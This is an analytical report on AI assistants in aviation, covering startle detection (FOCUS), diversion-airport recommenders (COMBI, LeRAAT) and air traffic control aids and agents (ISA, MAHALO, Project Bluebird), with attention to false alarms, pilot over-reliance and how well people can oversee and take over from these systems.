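Under EASA's objectives HF-01 to HF-03, a system should build its own situation representation, reinforce the user's awareness and support shared situation awareness. FOCUS does the first and attempts the second. Its representation combines aircraft data, the procedure for the event and the pilot's gaze. The gaze data are valuable because the pilot supplies them without effort, and a startled pilot flying by hand can't stop to tell an assistant what they have and haven't checked.

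However, a person can look straight at an instrument without taking in what it shows, as research on automation bias has found. FOCUS removes the box as soon as the pilot glances at the parameter, so a pilot could clear every box without understanding why the speed is falling. Duchevet and colleagues claim only that FOCUS supports perception, the first of Endsley's three levels. Shared awareness of an emergency also requires agreement on what has happened and what will happen next.

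Much less information flows from FOCUS to the pilot. The pilot sees a box around the vertical speed but not which event FOCUS has identified or which procedure it is following. The flight bag summarises the assistant's assessment, so Kirwan's review answered "yes" to whether the user can access it. But the review also recorded that the emergency kept pilots from using the flight bag, which is when they needed the summary.

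The pilot can't correct the assistant's assessment of the situation either. Kirwan's review confirms that pilots cannot modify FOCUS's parameters. They can ignore FOCUS or switch it off, but they can't tell it that it has identified the wrong event. HF-03, by contrast, would have the system revise its representation at the user's request.

Kirwan attributes the lack of interest in explanations to the short time available, and suggests that pilots might want them in a less obvious emergency, such as an electronics failure. EASA also accepts that explanations can wait when time is short. The reason for a highlight can wait until after landing, but the pilot needs to know immediately which event FOCUS is responding to, in case it is following the wrong procedure. A two-word label on the main flight display, such as "lightning strike", would take less time to read than any explanation.

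HF-03 could then become a requirement that an evaluator can test: "Five seconds after the first highlight, the pilot can name the event the assistant is responding to." The usual method, SAGAT, freezes the simulation, which gives a startled pilot time to recover, so experimenters could probably use only the first freeze in each run.

### When FOCUS is wrong

**It detects startle that isn't there.** Sharma and colleagues, who include two of FOCUS's designers, tested how well classifiers recognise startle from heart activity, blood flow, breathing and skin conductance. The 34 participants had no flying experience and did a desk-based task that imitates a pilot's workload. Half heard a 100-decibel noise, and the other half saw their screen suddenly switch to reversed video. The best classifier distinguished startle from the normal state before it with 88.8% accuracy, using three seconds of data.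 When classifiers also had to recognise surprise, the best accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Those figures are promising for a laboratory but far too low for continuous use in a cockpit. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows. If the classifier misjudged ordinary windows as often as it erred overall, the number of false detections per hour would be:

1,200 × (1 − 0.888) ≈ 134

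A finished system would do better by combining successive windows, but it would also have to work in turbulence, during demanding landings and with pilots whose bodies react differently. The dataset was also small, with only 17 samples of each state.

Flight data could help reduce false alerts. An earlier assistant called FETA told pilots to check an instrument whenever their gaze differed too much from the habits of experienced crews, which led to false alerts. Causse and colleagues report that other researchers greatly reduced unnecessary alerts in this kind of system by also checking the flight parameters to see whether the lapse mattered. FOCUS could similarly require a bang, a failure or an abrupt aircraft movement before it classifies the pilot as startled.

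Neither EASA's objectives nor HAIKU's published questions set a limit on false activations. The closest existing rule is § 25.1322, on crew alerts, under which manufacturers must minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. A related flaw is that FOCUS's off switch is on the flight bag, which pilots ignored during the emergency. This would conflict with CS 25.1302, which requires controls to be within reach and usable when the crew need them. A button on the control stick would be easier to use.

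If the assistant misses a real startle, the pilot can switch FOCUS on by hand, but being startled makes that harder to remember. An evaluation should report missed startles separately from false alarms, because a single accuracy figure combines the two.

**It misreads the event.** FOCUS takes its data from the aircraft, so if lightning damages a speed sensor, the assistant might draw the pilot's attention to a false speed and away from the attitude and engine power that would keep the aircraft flying. HF-06 requires the system to share its diagnosis, which would give the pilot a chance to spot the mistake. HAIKU's requirement for displays that bypass the AI helps only if those displays have another source of data. The last protection is HAIKU's question about whether users have seen wrong AI advice in training. Kirwan reports that users in all three HAIKU trials noticed when something was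 incorrect, usually because of an error in the assistant's database. A stronger test would be to have FOCUS highlight the wrong instrument on purpose and measure how long pilots follow it.

In the first round, FOCUS's highlight stayed on when the eye tracker missed the pilots' glances. One of HAIKU's questions is whether the system makes it clear when the situation behind an alert is resolved, and for FOCUS the answer would have been no. A pilot who has checked the heading three times and still sees a red box may start looking for a problem that doesn't exist.

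**FOCUS competes with other alerts.** In a cockpit, red normally means that the crew must act immediately, but FOCUS uses a red box to show that the pilot hasn't looked at something for a while, even if its value is normal. § 25.1322 restricts the use of red for anything other than crew alerts, so the colour, which the pilots complained was too strong, is also a certification problem.

The voice callouts can also conflict with TCAS. A TCAS order can itself startle a pilot, so FOCUS might call "vertical speed!" during a TCAS order to climb. FETA's spoken alerts raised a similar concern about talking over air traffic control. HAIKU's requirement that an assistant not interfere with existing alerts covers the TCAS conflict, but designers need to turn it into a priority order that also includes stall warnings and radio calls.

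### What five or twelve pilots can show

Small trials usually reveal common problems but often miss rare ones. If a flaw affects one pilot in three, a trial with five pilots has an 87% chance of revealing it. The first round exposed the stuck boxes, the unnoticed wristband and the unused flight bag before anyone built more of the system. For a flaw that affects one pilot in twenty, the chance is only 23% with five pilots and 46% with twelve. Such a flaw could still do serious harm in an assistant for rare emergencies.

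The choice of event matters as much as the number of pilots. A lightning strike is frightening, but its cause is obvious and flying the approach by hand is a familiar task. Attention guidance is most useful, and most dangerous, when the pilot doesn't know what has happened. The cargo shift came closer to that situation, but only three pilots flew that scenario and they found it much less startling.

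Researchers also cannot assume that directing a pilot's gaze improves the flying. FETA got five pilots to look at the instruments it monitored, but their workload and speed errors rose slightly in easier scenarios, while their heading accuracy tended to improve in harder ones. A trial of FOCUS would have to measure how well pilots control the aircraft with and without the assistant. Such a comparison is feasible even with few participants. In a trial of HARVIS, an earlier assistant that some of FOCUS's designers worked on, seven pilots flew approaches with and without the assistant and made more accurate and timely decisions about abandoning a landing when they had its help.

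The comparison should also include pilots trained to manage startle themselves. *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* (Masson, 2026) summarises EASA-funded research on such training. The researchers tested a technique with forty KLM pilots in sessions designed to fit an airline's normal recurrent training. Duchevet and colleagues argue that startled pilots find such procedures hard to apply, which is a good reason to build an assistant. But the pilots in their own study had the same difficulty with the breathing light. Training also needs no sensors, classifier or extra alerts in the cockpit.

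## AI advice on where to divert

A crew looking for another airport usually has minutes to decide, rather than the seconds a startled pilot has to act. In that time, the crew can compare options, ask an AI assistant for its reasons and overrule it. The extra time also lets researchers measure how often pilots accept bad advice.

### How crews choose another airport

A diversion is a landing somewhere other than the planned destination, for example because of a technical fault, a sick passenger or an airport closure. If the flight plan includes an alternate airport, the crew study its weather and facilities before departure and keep monitoring them in flight. However, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz note in *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* that nobody can prepare for every combination of incident, terrain and weather. If a storm closes both the destination and the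 alternate, the crew have to look for another airport while in flight.

The crew first need an airport where the aircraft can land safely. That depends on the weather, the crosswind, the fuel left on arrival and the stop margin, which is the runway left once the aircraft has stopped. A fault can change these figures. For example, an aircraft with stuck flaps burns more fuel and needs a longer runway. The crew also check official notices for closed runways and broken equipment. Some of the remaining airports will suit the airline and its passengers better, because the airline has a maintenance contract there or passengers can easily travel on. Traffic matters too, because if the destination has closed, other flights heading there also need somewhere to land.

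Many airlines teach crews to make the decision using a method called FOR-DEC: gather the facts, list the options, weigh the risks and benefits, decide, execute the decision, and check whether it is still right. The dash stands for a pause before deciding.

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports that the search for a diversion airport takes 12 to 15 minutes. An airliner cruising at 840 km/h covers about 170 to 210 km in that time, so an airport that was within reach at the start may no longer be. According to DLR, the German Aerospace Center, crews who are short of time or information often settle for a nearby or familiar airport even when a better one exists.

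### COMBI

COMBI is HAIKU's diversion assistant. Its name refers to a "bidirectional communicator" between people and machines. Jaime Diaz-Pineda of the avionics company Thales won a European defence innovation award for the concept in 2022, according to *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2026). Thales worked with the aircraft manufacturer Embraer and two research groups in Bordeaux to adapt it for airliners.

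COMBI combines data on European airports with the current weather, the aircraft's characteristics, its fuel and altitude, and the passenger list. In less than a minute, a machine learning model finds up to three airports within reach and shows them on a moving map and in an icon display. A further layer of explanation shows which factors the model prioritised. The crew can pick an airport, question the selection or ignore it.

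The crew tell COMBI what they want from the diversion by ranking three goals, or "intentions". *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, by Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, lists these as passenger comfort, airline profitability and "pilot cognitive comfort", meaning a plan that spares the pilot mental effort. COMBI scores each option on all three. The crew cannot rank safety. COMBI offers only options that meet its safety conditions, such as the legal minimum of fuel, and displays safety as a grey bar fixed at 100%.

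In a first trial in 2024, six airline pilots talked through a mock-up of a flight from Marseille to Munich. They compared three versions of the system, named after EASA's AI levels. The 1B version offered three routes. The 2A version offered a single route when the threat was minor, and otherwise worked like 1B. The 2B version offered two routes. One spread the losses on the lower-ranked goals evenly, and the other weighed those losses against the gain on the top goal. Pilots found 1B the most useful and 2A the least. They decided fastest with 2A, and the researchers thought the pilots might have accepted its single route even when it wasn't the best for them.

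The names of the versions are misleading. In all three, the pilot chose the route and COMBI entered it into the flight management system only on request, so the pilot had the same authority in each. The trial compared ways of presenting options and provides little evidence about how cooperation differs from collaboration. Pilots also found "cognitive comfort" hard to interpret, which is a problem if they are supposed to rank it against other goals.

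Kirwan reports that twelve pilots took part in COMBI's simulations. He expects COMBI to save at least ten minutes of work for the pilot who isn't flying. He reports that the icons and explanations helped when pilots did not know the airports, but he gives no figures for the quality of their decisions or for how often they followed a poor suggestion.

### How a change of priority changes the ranking

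The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose storms have closed the destination and the planned alternate, and three other airports pass every safety check. Airport A has good onward trains but high fees, B is one of the airline's bases, and C is quiet and familiar to the crew. An assistant scores each airport from 0 to 10 on the three goals.

| Airport | Passenger comfort | Airline profitability | Pilot's cognitive comfort | Fuel above the legal minimum |
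|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 25 minutes |
| B | 4 | 9 | 6 | 8 minutes |
| C | 5 | 5 | 9 | 30 minutes |

The assistant multiplies the score for the crew's top priority by 0.6, the next by 0.3 and the last by 0.1, and adds the results. If the crew rank passenger comfort first, profitability second and cognitive comfort last, A wins:

- A: 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.1
- B: 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.7
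- C: 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.4

If they put profitability ahead of passenger comfort, B wins:

- A: 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.6
- B: 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.2
- C: 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.4

Switching from A to B would also leave the crew with 17 minutes less spare fuel. Both airports meet the legal minimum, so a safety bar like COMBI's would show 100% for each. COMBI's mock-up listed the fuel at destination beside each route, so an attentive crew could notice the difference, but the scores would not reflect it. HAIKU's requirement that trade-offs be visible should cover such differences.

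Ranking the goals also gives the crew less control than it appears to, because the designers decide how much each position counts. With weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, A and B would tie at 6.25 if the crew ranked passenger comfort first.

### Recommending an airport or supporting the search

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested how such rankings affect pilots. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, most of them first officers. Each flew an Airbus A320 simulator alone, with a diversion assistant on a tablet. The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight, and each group used a different version:

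- **Baseline:** a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying time and fuel on arrival, but no AI.
- **Recommendations:** in an emergency, the same table sorted by the AI, with up to three airports marked as recommended.
- **Continuous support:** the table was available throughout the flight, with possible problems highlighted in yellow or red, and the AI recommended nothing.
- **Both:** highlights in normal flight, then recommendations in an emergency.

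The "AI" was a hand-tuned scoring formula, not machine learning, but it used so many criteria that pilots would have struggled to work out why it scored one airport above another. The researchers expected recommendations to make pilots reason backwards, starting from the suggested airport and checking it. They expected continuous support to help pilots reason forwards from the situation to their own choice.

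All the pilots faced the same three emergencies in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the AI gave good advice, which was meant to establish trust. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea north of Tenerife, and the AI recommended Casablanca.

In the third emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The AI recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, but this was risky because many other flights bound for Hamburg would also head there, and the AI had no data on traffic. Hanover had filled up in the real event on which the scenario was based. The researchers had told the pilots beforehand that the AI used only the information shown in its table.

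| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved over baseline after the engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

The difference between one pilot and six is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), although a strict correction for testing three AI versions would raise the p-value just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The differences between the AI versions are much less certain, because with only eight pilots per group, a result of six against three could easily be luck. The experiment is good evidence that recommendations can mislead pilots, but it doesn't establish that continuous support is safer.

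Continuous support could also steer pilots. Seven of the eight baseline pilots chose Berlin, and they either called its slightly wet runway not critical or didn't mention it. The AI versions highlighted the wet runway in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe. An assistant can therefore influence a decision without recommending anything. FOCUS's red boxes carry a similar risk.

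The Casablanca scenario shows why such experiments need a group without AI. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, defines over-reliance as accepting an AI's output when it is wrong or leaving a decision to the AI when that is inappropriate. All but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Seven of the eight baseline pilots, who had no AI, chose it too, because it was about ten minutes closer. Without the baseline group, the pilots' choice might have looked like over-reliance, since four pilots who had helped to design the scenario preferred Faro or Tenerife.

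Recommendations saved less time than one might expect. In the medical emergency, pilots who had both kinds of support decided about 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.07). Many pilots with both had already picked Casablanca during normal flight in case something urgent happened, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots with recommendations alone had to check the suggestion from scratch. Pilots lost the advantage of planning ahead after the engine failure because they spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved so far that they had to reorient themselves. When Hamburg closed, nobody was in a hurry and decision times did not differ significantly.

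Pilots could also edit the criteria behind the recommendations. When the AI did not recommend their favourite airport, some relaxed the criteria until it did, then took the result as confirmation. One pilot could not get the AI to recommend his airport and reconsidered his choice. Crews could adjust COMBI's priorities in the same way. To guard against this, an assistant could keep showing its original ranking after the crew change the settings.

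### Newer tools, including language models

The pilot studies that followed in 2025 and 2026 mostly measured whether pilots found a tool useful, not whether they caught its mistakes. In *DLR Project NICo*, González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025) put seven two-pilot crews in a full-motion simulator. The flaps jammed shortly after take-off, and several airports had bad weather. A tablet app ranked airports by distance, fuel on arrival, stop margin and crosswind, weighted equally unless the pilots changed the weights. The pilots liked the app and rated their workload at only 7.4 out of 100. But no crew flew without the app, and the fault was not urgent, so the app may have had little to do with the low workload.

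Unlike Zhang's study, which tested pilots alone, this study tested crews of two. Each pilot had a separate tablet, and the two were not synchronised. If the captain gave more weight to fuel and the first officer to crosswind, they could discuss different rankings without realising it. An assistant for two pilots should therefore be required to show both of them which weights are in use. In a related study, Paul and colleagues showed a prototype to 14 pilots over video calls. The pilots rated it favourably overall, but could not operate it themselves.

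*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connects a flight simulator to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. When a warning goes off or the pilot asks a question, the system collects flight data, warning messages and the weather at nearby airports. It then retrieves the ten most relevant passages from its library of manuals and has the model write advice based on them. Three professional pilots tried it with a suspected fuel leak and with a hydraulic failure on final approach. They particularly valued its suggestions of where to divert and why.

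Pilots who followed the system's advice resolved the situation faster than those who did not. This is weak evidence of the system's value, because a pilot who accepts advice without checking it will also finish sooner. The pilots wanted the system to have more information about runway directions and the official notices to crews. Without those notices, a language model could persuasively recommend an airport whose runway is closed.

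GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But rare mistakes could be harder for a crew to catch, since pilots who have seen only good advice have little reason to keep checking it. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests 12 newer models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with 219 runs per model. The models aren't given the procedures and can't look up checklists. This kind of benchmark can measure how often a model fails by itself, but researchers need pilots in the simulator to find out how often a crew would catch its mistakes.

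### Whether explanations help

EASA's explainability objectives are based on the assumption that explanations help users judge advice. Zhang and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments, mostly outside aviation, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions but often led people, including experts, to trust the AI blindly. Showing the AI's confidence level worked better, although a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

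A 2025 experiment outside aviation, *AI Knows Best?*, compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than those who decided without them, whether the AI gave a bare label, written reasons or highlighted text. Tutors were less likely than the public to over-rely on the AI in several conditions, but the two groups did not differ significantly when it gave only written reasons. Expertise may therefore protect people from a plausible explanation less than one would hope, though pilots are trained to cross-check and may behave differently.

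More basically, the Hanover case shows that an explanation can be valid, as EASA requires, and still leave out the fact that should change the decision. The table explaining the recommendation accurately listed the AI's criteria and highlighted any that an airport failed to meet. It did not help pilots spot the problem because traffic was not among the criteria.

The pilots' questions suggest that explanations would be more useful if they stated what the AI had considered. Only three asked why the AI had recommended a particular airport, while 17 asked what it had taken into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach. A note beside Hanover reading "traffic not considered" would answer that kind of question. The general warning at the start of the study wasn't enough, but a reminder at the moment of decision might work better. The experiment did not vary explanations separately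 from recommendations, so it can't show whether better explanations would have prevented the error.

Another approach is to use a model that is simple enough to read. Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026), in *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, used a survey in which 46 participants ranked three airports in each of 12 scenarios. The researchers combined the 36 airports into 7,140 sets of three, estimated which airport pilots would prefer in each, and trained three models to predict the answer:

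- Rules with simple thresholds, such as a maximum crosswind, were right 78% of the time.
- A neural network was right 82% of the time.
- Rules based on ellipsoids, which can capture how several factors interact, were right 86% of the time.

The researchers consider the ellipsoid rules the best compromise but acknowledge that the geometry is difficult to interpret. A pilot could understand the simple thresholds, but they were the least accurate. The accuracy percentages measure agreement with preferences estimated from only 12 scenarios, not how often a model picked a safe airport.

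A model that learns pilots' preferences may also learn their biases. COMBI's developers were adjusting its training to fit pilots' expertise and preferences, which should make its suggestions more acceptable. But some pilots in Zhang's study said many colleagues had a bias against diverting to Africa that was unwarranted in the heart attack scenario. An assistant trained on those colleagues' choices would tend to agree with a biased crew when they most needed a second opinion. In this scenario, it might have recommended Faro, which would have delayed the passenger by about ten minutes.

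### Whether the crew still decides

Companies are already developing tools of this kind for the cockpit. AVweb reported that Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition at EASA's AI Days in September 2026. Conference attendees voted for the medal winners, so the competition was not a test of safety. The tool helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and the company intends its reasoning to be traceable. "The pilot remains the decision-maker," Kairós says. Helping pilots compare options is closer to supporting their reasoning than to giving them an answer, but the Hanover result suggests that this alone does not prevent over-reliance.

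HAIKU's requirements include the question, "If human-AI negotiation is possible, does the human make the final call?" COMBI meets this requirement, and so would the assistant that recommended Hanover, because all six pilots who followed its advice made the final call themselves. By then, the assistant had chosen which airports to recommend, their order and which factors to count. A requirement that "the crew decides" has to cover these earlier steps too.

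A testable version could read: "When the top-ranked airport has a flaw that the assistant cannot detect, crews with the assistant choose that airport no more often than crews without it." If one crew in eight would choose the flawed airport unaided, a trial would need roughly 120 crews per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to one in four with the assistant. Airline pilots are expensive and hard to recruit, so manufacturers would probably have to combine results from several trials.

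Designers can also hide the AI's recommendations until the crew has reached its own decision, as some of Zhang's pilots suggested. One compared this to crew resource management, in which a captain holds back an opinion so that the first officer can speak freely. In other fields, making users wait for the AI's answer has reduced over-reliance, but users dislike it, and a crew with a dying passenger may not have time to wait. A two-pilot crew could avoid most of the delay if one pilot formed a view from the basic airport data while the other consulted the assistant. A pilot flying alone would have to choose an airport before seeing the recommendations.

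## AI in air traffic control: runway sequencing, conflict advice and agents that control a sector

COMBI, the diversion assistant, enters a route only when a pilot asks it to, but HAIKU's assistant for tower controllers changes the order in which aircraft use the runway unless the controller stops it. This is partly because traffic keeps moving while a controller thinks, so advice may be out of date by the time the controller responds.

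### A runway order that changes by default

HAIKU developed the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) with Skyway, a Spanish air navigation service provider, for Alicante airport. Alicante has a single runway, so take-offs have to fit between landings. ISA uses a neural network and a database of tens of thousands of landings in varied conditions to predict when each aircraft will land. It then numbers the flights in runway order on the controller's electronic strips, the on-screen labels for each flight.

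In an example from Kirwan and colleagues, a Ryanair flight is due to land first, a KLM flight to take off second and a British Airways flight to land third. The British Airways flight then approaches faster than expected, which changes the order. To illustrate why with invented figures, suppose the British Airways flight is 6 nautical miles from the runway when the Ryanair flight touches down. The Ryanair flight needs 50 seconds to leave the runway, and the KLM flight then needs 90 seconds to line up and take off, a total of 140 seconds.

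- At an average of 140 knots, the British Airways flight arrives after 6 ÷ 140 × 3,600 ≈ 154 seconds, so the KLM flight can go first.
- At an average of 170 knots, it arrives after 6 ÷ 170 × 3,600 ≈ 127 seconds, so the KLM flight has to wait.

ISA moves the British Airways flight to position 2 and marks the change with an arrow on its strip. If the controller asks why, ISA shows one line saying that the KLM flight's take-off window is now too small. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, one line was usually enough, given how little time controllers had to accept or reject the change. Controllers can't adjust ISA's parameters, but they can trigger a new sequence if they disagree, or switch ISA off. If they do nothing for a short time, the new order takes effect.

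The published descriptions cover the order on the strips and don't mention ISA giving instructions to pilots. Presumably the controller would still clear each aircraft to land or take off, which would give them another chance to catch a mistake. But controllers plan from their strips, and one who hasn't noticed a change may follow an order they didn't choose.

A controller's lack of response is therefore poor evidence that they agree with the new order. They may be talking to another aircraft or watching the runway, and ISA cannot distinguish these cases from agreement. In the first simulations, some participants overlooked the arrows altogether.

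Controllers told the HAIKU team that they would probably use ISA mainly when their workload was high, partly to maintain their own sequencing skills. But they would then be relying on the default rule when they had the least time to review each change, and they would have had little chance to learn ISA's weaknesses in quieter periods.

If the tower's procedures required someone to validate a change of sequence, ISA would have to request a check from the controller under EASA's cross-check objective, HF-04. An arrow and a blinking strip show that the sequence has changed but don't request a check, and they work only if the controller is looking at the screen. When Kirwan and colleagues reviewed the design, the team had not yet considered adding a sound. A sound would help a controller who was looking out of the window, though it could also interrupt a radio call.

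Keeping the old order until the controller accepts the new one isn't safe either, because in the example the old order has the KLM flight taking off in front of a fast arrival. A default that depends on the type of change would be better. Holding a departure delays it by a minute or two, and the controller can easily reverse the hold. Sending a departure out ahead of an arrival is much harder to undo once the aircraft is on the runway. ISA could hold departures by default but wait for the controller's explicit acceptance before moving one forward.

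Kirwan and colleagues also noted that if the connection between ISA and the display failed, the numbers on the strips would stop updating, and the controller might assume that the sequence didn't need to change. The controller at Überlingen was in a similar position with his conflict alert. The reviewers concluded that controllers must always be able to see whether the connection is working. They also found that unannounced traffic, such as flight school aircraft, appears on the radar without a strip or a place in the sequence, so the controller has to create a strip by hand and work out where the aircraft fits.

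Controllers who tried ISA in Skyway's tower simulator in Madrid found the early warning of busy periods useful. Kirwan doesn't report how many took part, how often they rejected a sequence, or how often they missed a sequence they would have rejected. The last figure would be the most useful for deciding whether the default rule is acceptable.

### Conflict advice in the controller's own style

The MAHALO project gave its AI agent more of the controller's work. The agent accepted aircraft into a simulated sector, cleared them to climb or descend, and handed them over to the next sector. It also looked for conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to come closer than the required separation, typically 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. When the agent found a conflict, it advised a new heading for one of the aircraft, and the controller had to respond.

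*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the choice behind the project, which is whether to build AI that solves problems as the controller would or AI that explains itself. Explanations should matter most when the AI's solution differs from the controller's.

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, is the main account of the experiments. It reports 34 participants, although *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* reports 20 in the first simulation and 16 in the second. After excluding faulty data, the researchers analysed results from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, who averaged 21 and 17 years in the job respectively.

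Each controller first solved 36 short conflicts without help. Four to six weeks later, they returned to work with the agent, whose advice came in three styles:

- personal advice, which followed the controller's own earlier solutions;
- group advice, which followed the solutions of the controllers in the study as a whole;
- optimised advice, which ignored preferences and aimed to keep the aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

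The researchers also varied how much the display explained. At the lowest level, the controller saw only a line showing the advised heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The highest level added a text explanation, including the intended distance between the aircraft. Each controller completed 18 runs, covering all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios. They could accept the advice, change the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. The controllers in Sweden could also reject the advice and work with the other aircraft.

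The style of the advice affected how often controllers accepted it, how much they agreed with it and how similar they thought it was to their own solution. Advice matched to the individual controller's style did best, while advice matched to the group's style brought no added benefit. The distance the advice left between aircraft mattered most. For example, a controller who prefers to keep aircraft 8 miles apart may dislike advice that aims for 6, even though both are legal.

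The amount of explanation had no main effect, but it interacted with style, because controllers who could see the target distance found it easier to compare the advice with their own preference. They responded better if the two matched. Cocchioni and colleagues warn that more explanation can therefore reduce acceptance.

The controllers rated their workload from 0 to 100 after each run, but Westin and colleagues' abstract doesn't list workload among the effects of style. The case for personal advice therefore rests mainly on acceptance and agreement. However, in an earlier project, MUFASA, sixteen controllers responded faster to advice when it was a disguised replay of their own earlier solution.

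Explanations may still be useful despite these null results. The researchers analysed the two simulations separately, and groups of 18 and 14 could easily miss a small effect. Each controller also dealt with the same two conflicts nine times, so explanations may have added little by the later runs.

The researchers intended to use a neural network to learn each controller's style, but 36 conflicts per person did not provide enough data. They instead built the personal models from consistent patterns in each controller's solutions, so the experiment does not show that AI can learn a controller's style. An operational system would need to collect far more data on each controller, and controllers would have to be told what it recorded and who could see it.

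More seriously, acceptance is a poor measure of safety. If a more detailed explanation makes controllers reject bad advice, lower acceptance is a good result. Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that a system doesn't need to be transparent as long as it is "doing the right thing", but a controller can't always tell whether it is, and advice in a familiar style may be the easiest to accept without checking. The study didn't test whether controllers would notice unsafe advice under any of the nine combinations.

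Personalised advice would also reproduce a controller's bad habits, much as a diversion assistant trained on pilots' choices could repeat their biases. It could make handovers harder too, because the incoming controller would inherit traffic arranged to suit someone else. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the system looks for the best solution, takes individual preferences into account where appropriate and explains its solution when it differs from the controller's. They also suspect that machine learning is better suited to planning traffic across several sectors in advance than to resolving conflicts as they arise, because controllers need tools whose behaviour they can predict.

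### Project Bluebird puts AI agents through a trainee's exam

Project Bluebird is developing agents that can control a whole sector. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the main air traffic control provider in the UK. The agents work in a "digital twin", a simulation of UK airspace that the partners calibrated with records of real flights.

The project assessed the agents much as NATS assesses its trainees. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted the five-month basic course for new area controllers. The agents could practise on about 30 exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. For the exam, each agent controlled three unseen 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A certified assessor then graded each area of competence as satisfactory or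 unsatisfactory, and a candidate needed a satisfactory grade in every area to pass.

Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the exam. Hawk follows rules that its developers derived from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon searches for the most efficient set of routes and altitudes that keeps all the aircraft apart. Both failed in January 2025. Hawk's developers then revised it, and it did much better in August 2025 but failed again.

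| Agent and exam date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The assessor's written comments helped the developers improve Hawk. In the first round, several aircraft left the sector at the wrong altitude, and Hawk's plans didn't always appear to take the overall traffic situation into account. The developers changed its rules so that it identified conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. In the second round, every aircraft left at the agreed altitude.

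Neither agent let aircraft come too close together, but safety was still unsatisfactory because NATS teaches trainees to *ensure* separation. If one aircraft is climbing and another will cross its path at a higher altitude, an agent might calculate that they will pass 6 miles apart and let the climb continue. A well-trained controller would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they had passed. The aircraft would then stay apart even if the wind changed, a pilot responded late or the controller gave no further instructions. The assessor found that Hawk failed to ensure separation six times and gave one unsafe clearance.

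This standard is especially important when a person has to take over from an agent. The controller has time to understand the situation if every aircraft is already on a safe path, but if the agent's plan depends on an instruction it would have given 40 seconds later, the controller has to discover that instruction and give it in time. Leaving the traffic in a safe state therefore makes it much easier to meet HAIKU's requirement that people have enough information to take over safely.

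In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS gives a lack of processing power as another reason for the poor results in the first trials. The team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, but he considers its design sound. Faster software could well improve an agent's planning, but it would probably not make the agent ensure separation unless the developers also changed its objective.

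The exam gives Bluebird a standard for passing, which HAIKU's 165 questions lack. That standard depends on judgement, so Carvell and colleagues checked whether instructors agreed with one another. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which is well above chance, though instructors could still disagree about a single run. They were as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees.

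Even a pass would not have made an agent a qualified controller. The basic course is only the first stage of training, and the project left out two of the course's six areas of competence, communication and human factors. The agents sent instructions through software instead of speaking to pilots, and agreements with neighbouring sectors were already in place in the exercises. The exam also tested each agent working alone, so it didn't measure how well a person could supervise one.

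### Supervising an agent that controls the traffic

Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, describe two ways that controllers might work with such agents. A controller could run the sector and accept or reject the agent's recommendations, or the agent could run it while the controller supervised and intervened. In the second case, the controller would have to keep track of the agent's plan, judge each instruction and step in before a poor one caused trouble.

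Bluebird has begun to study how well controllers can do this. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports sessions in which controllers watched Hawk and Falcon and commented aloud. When a controller selected an aircraft, the display highlighted the other traffic that the agent treated as relevant to it. For Falcon, the display also showed the agent's planned routes.

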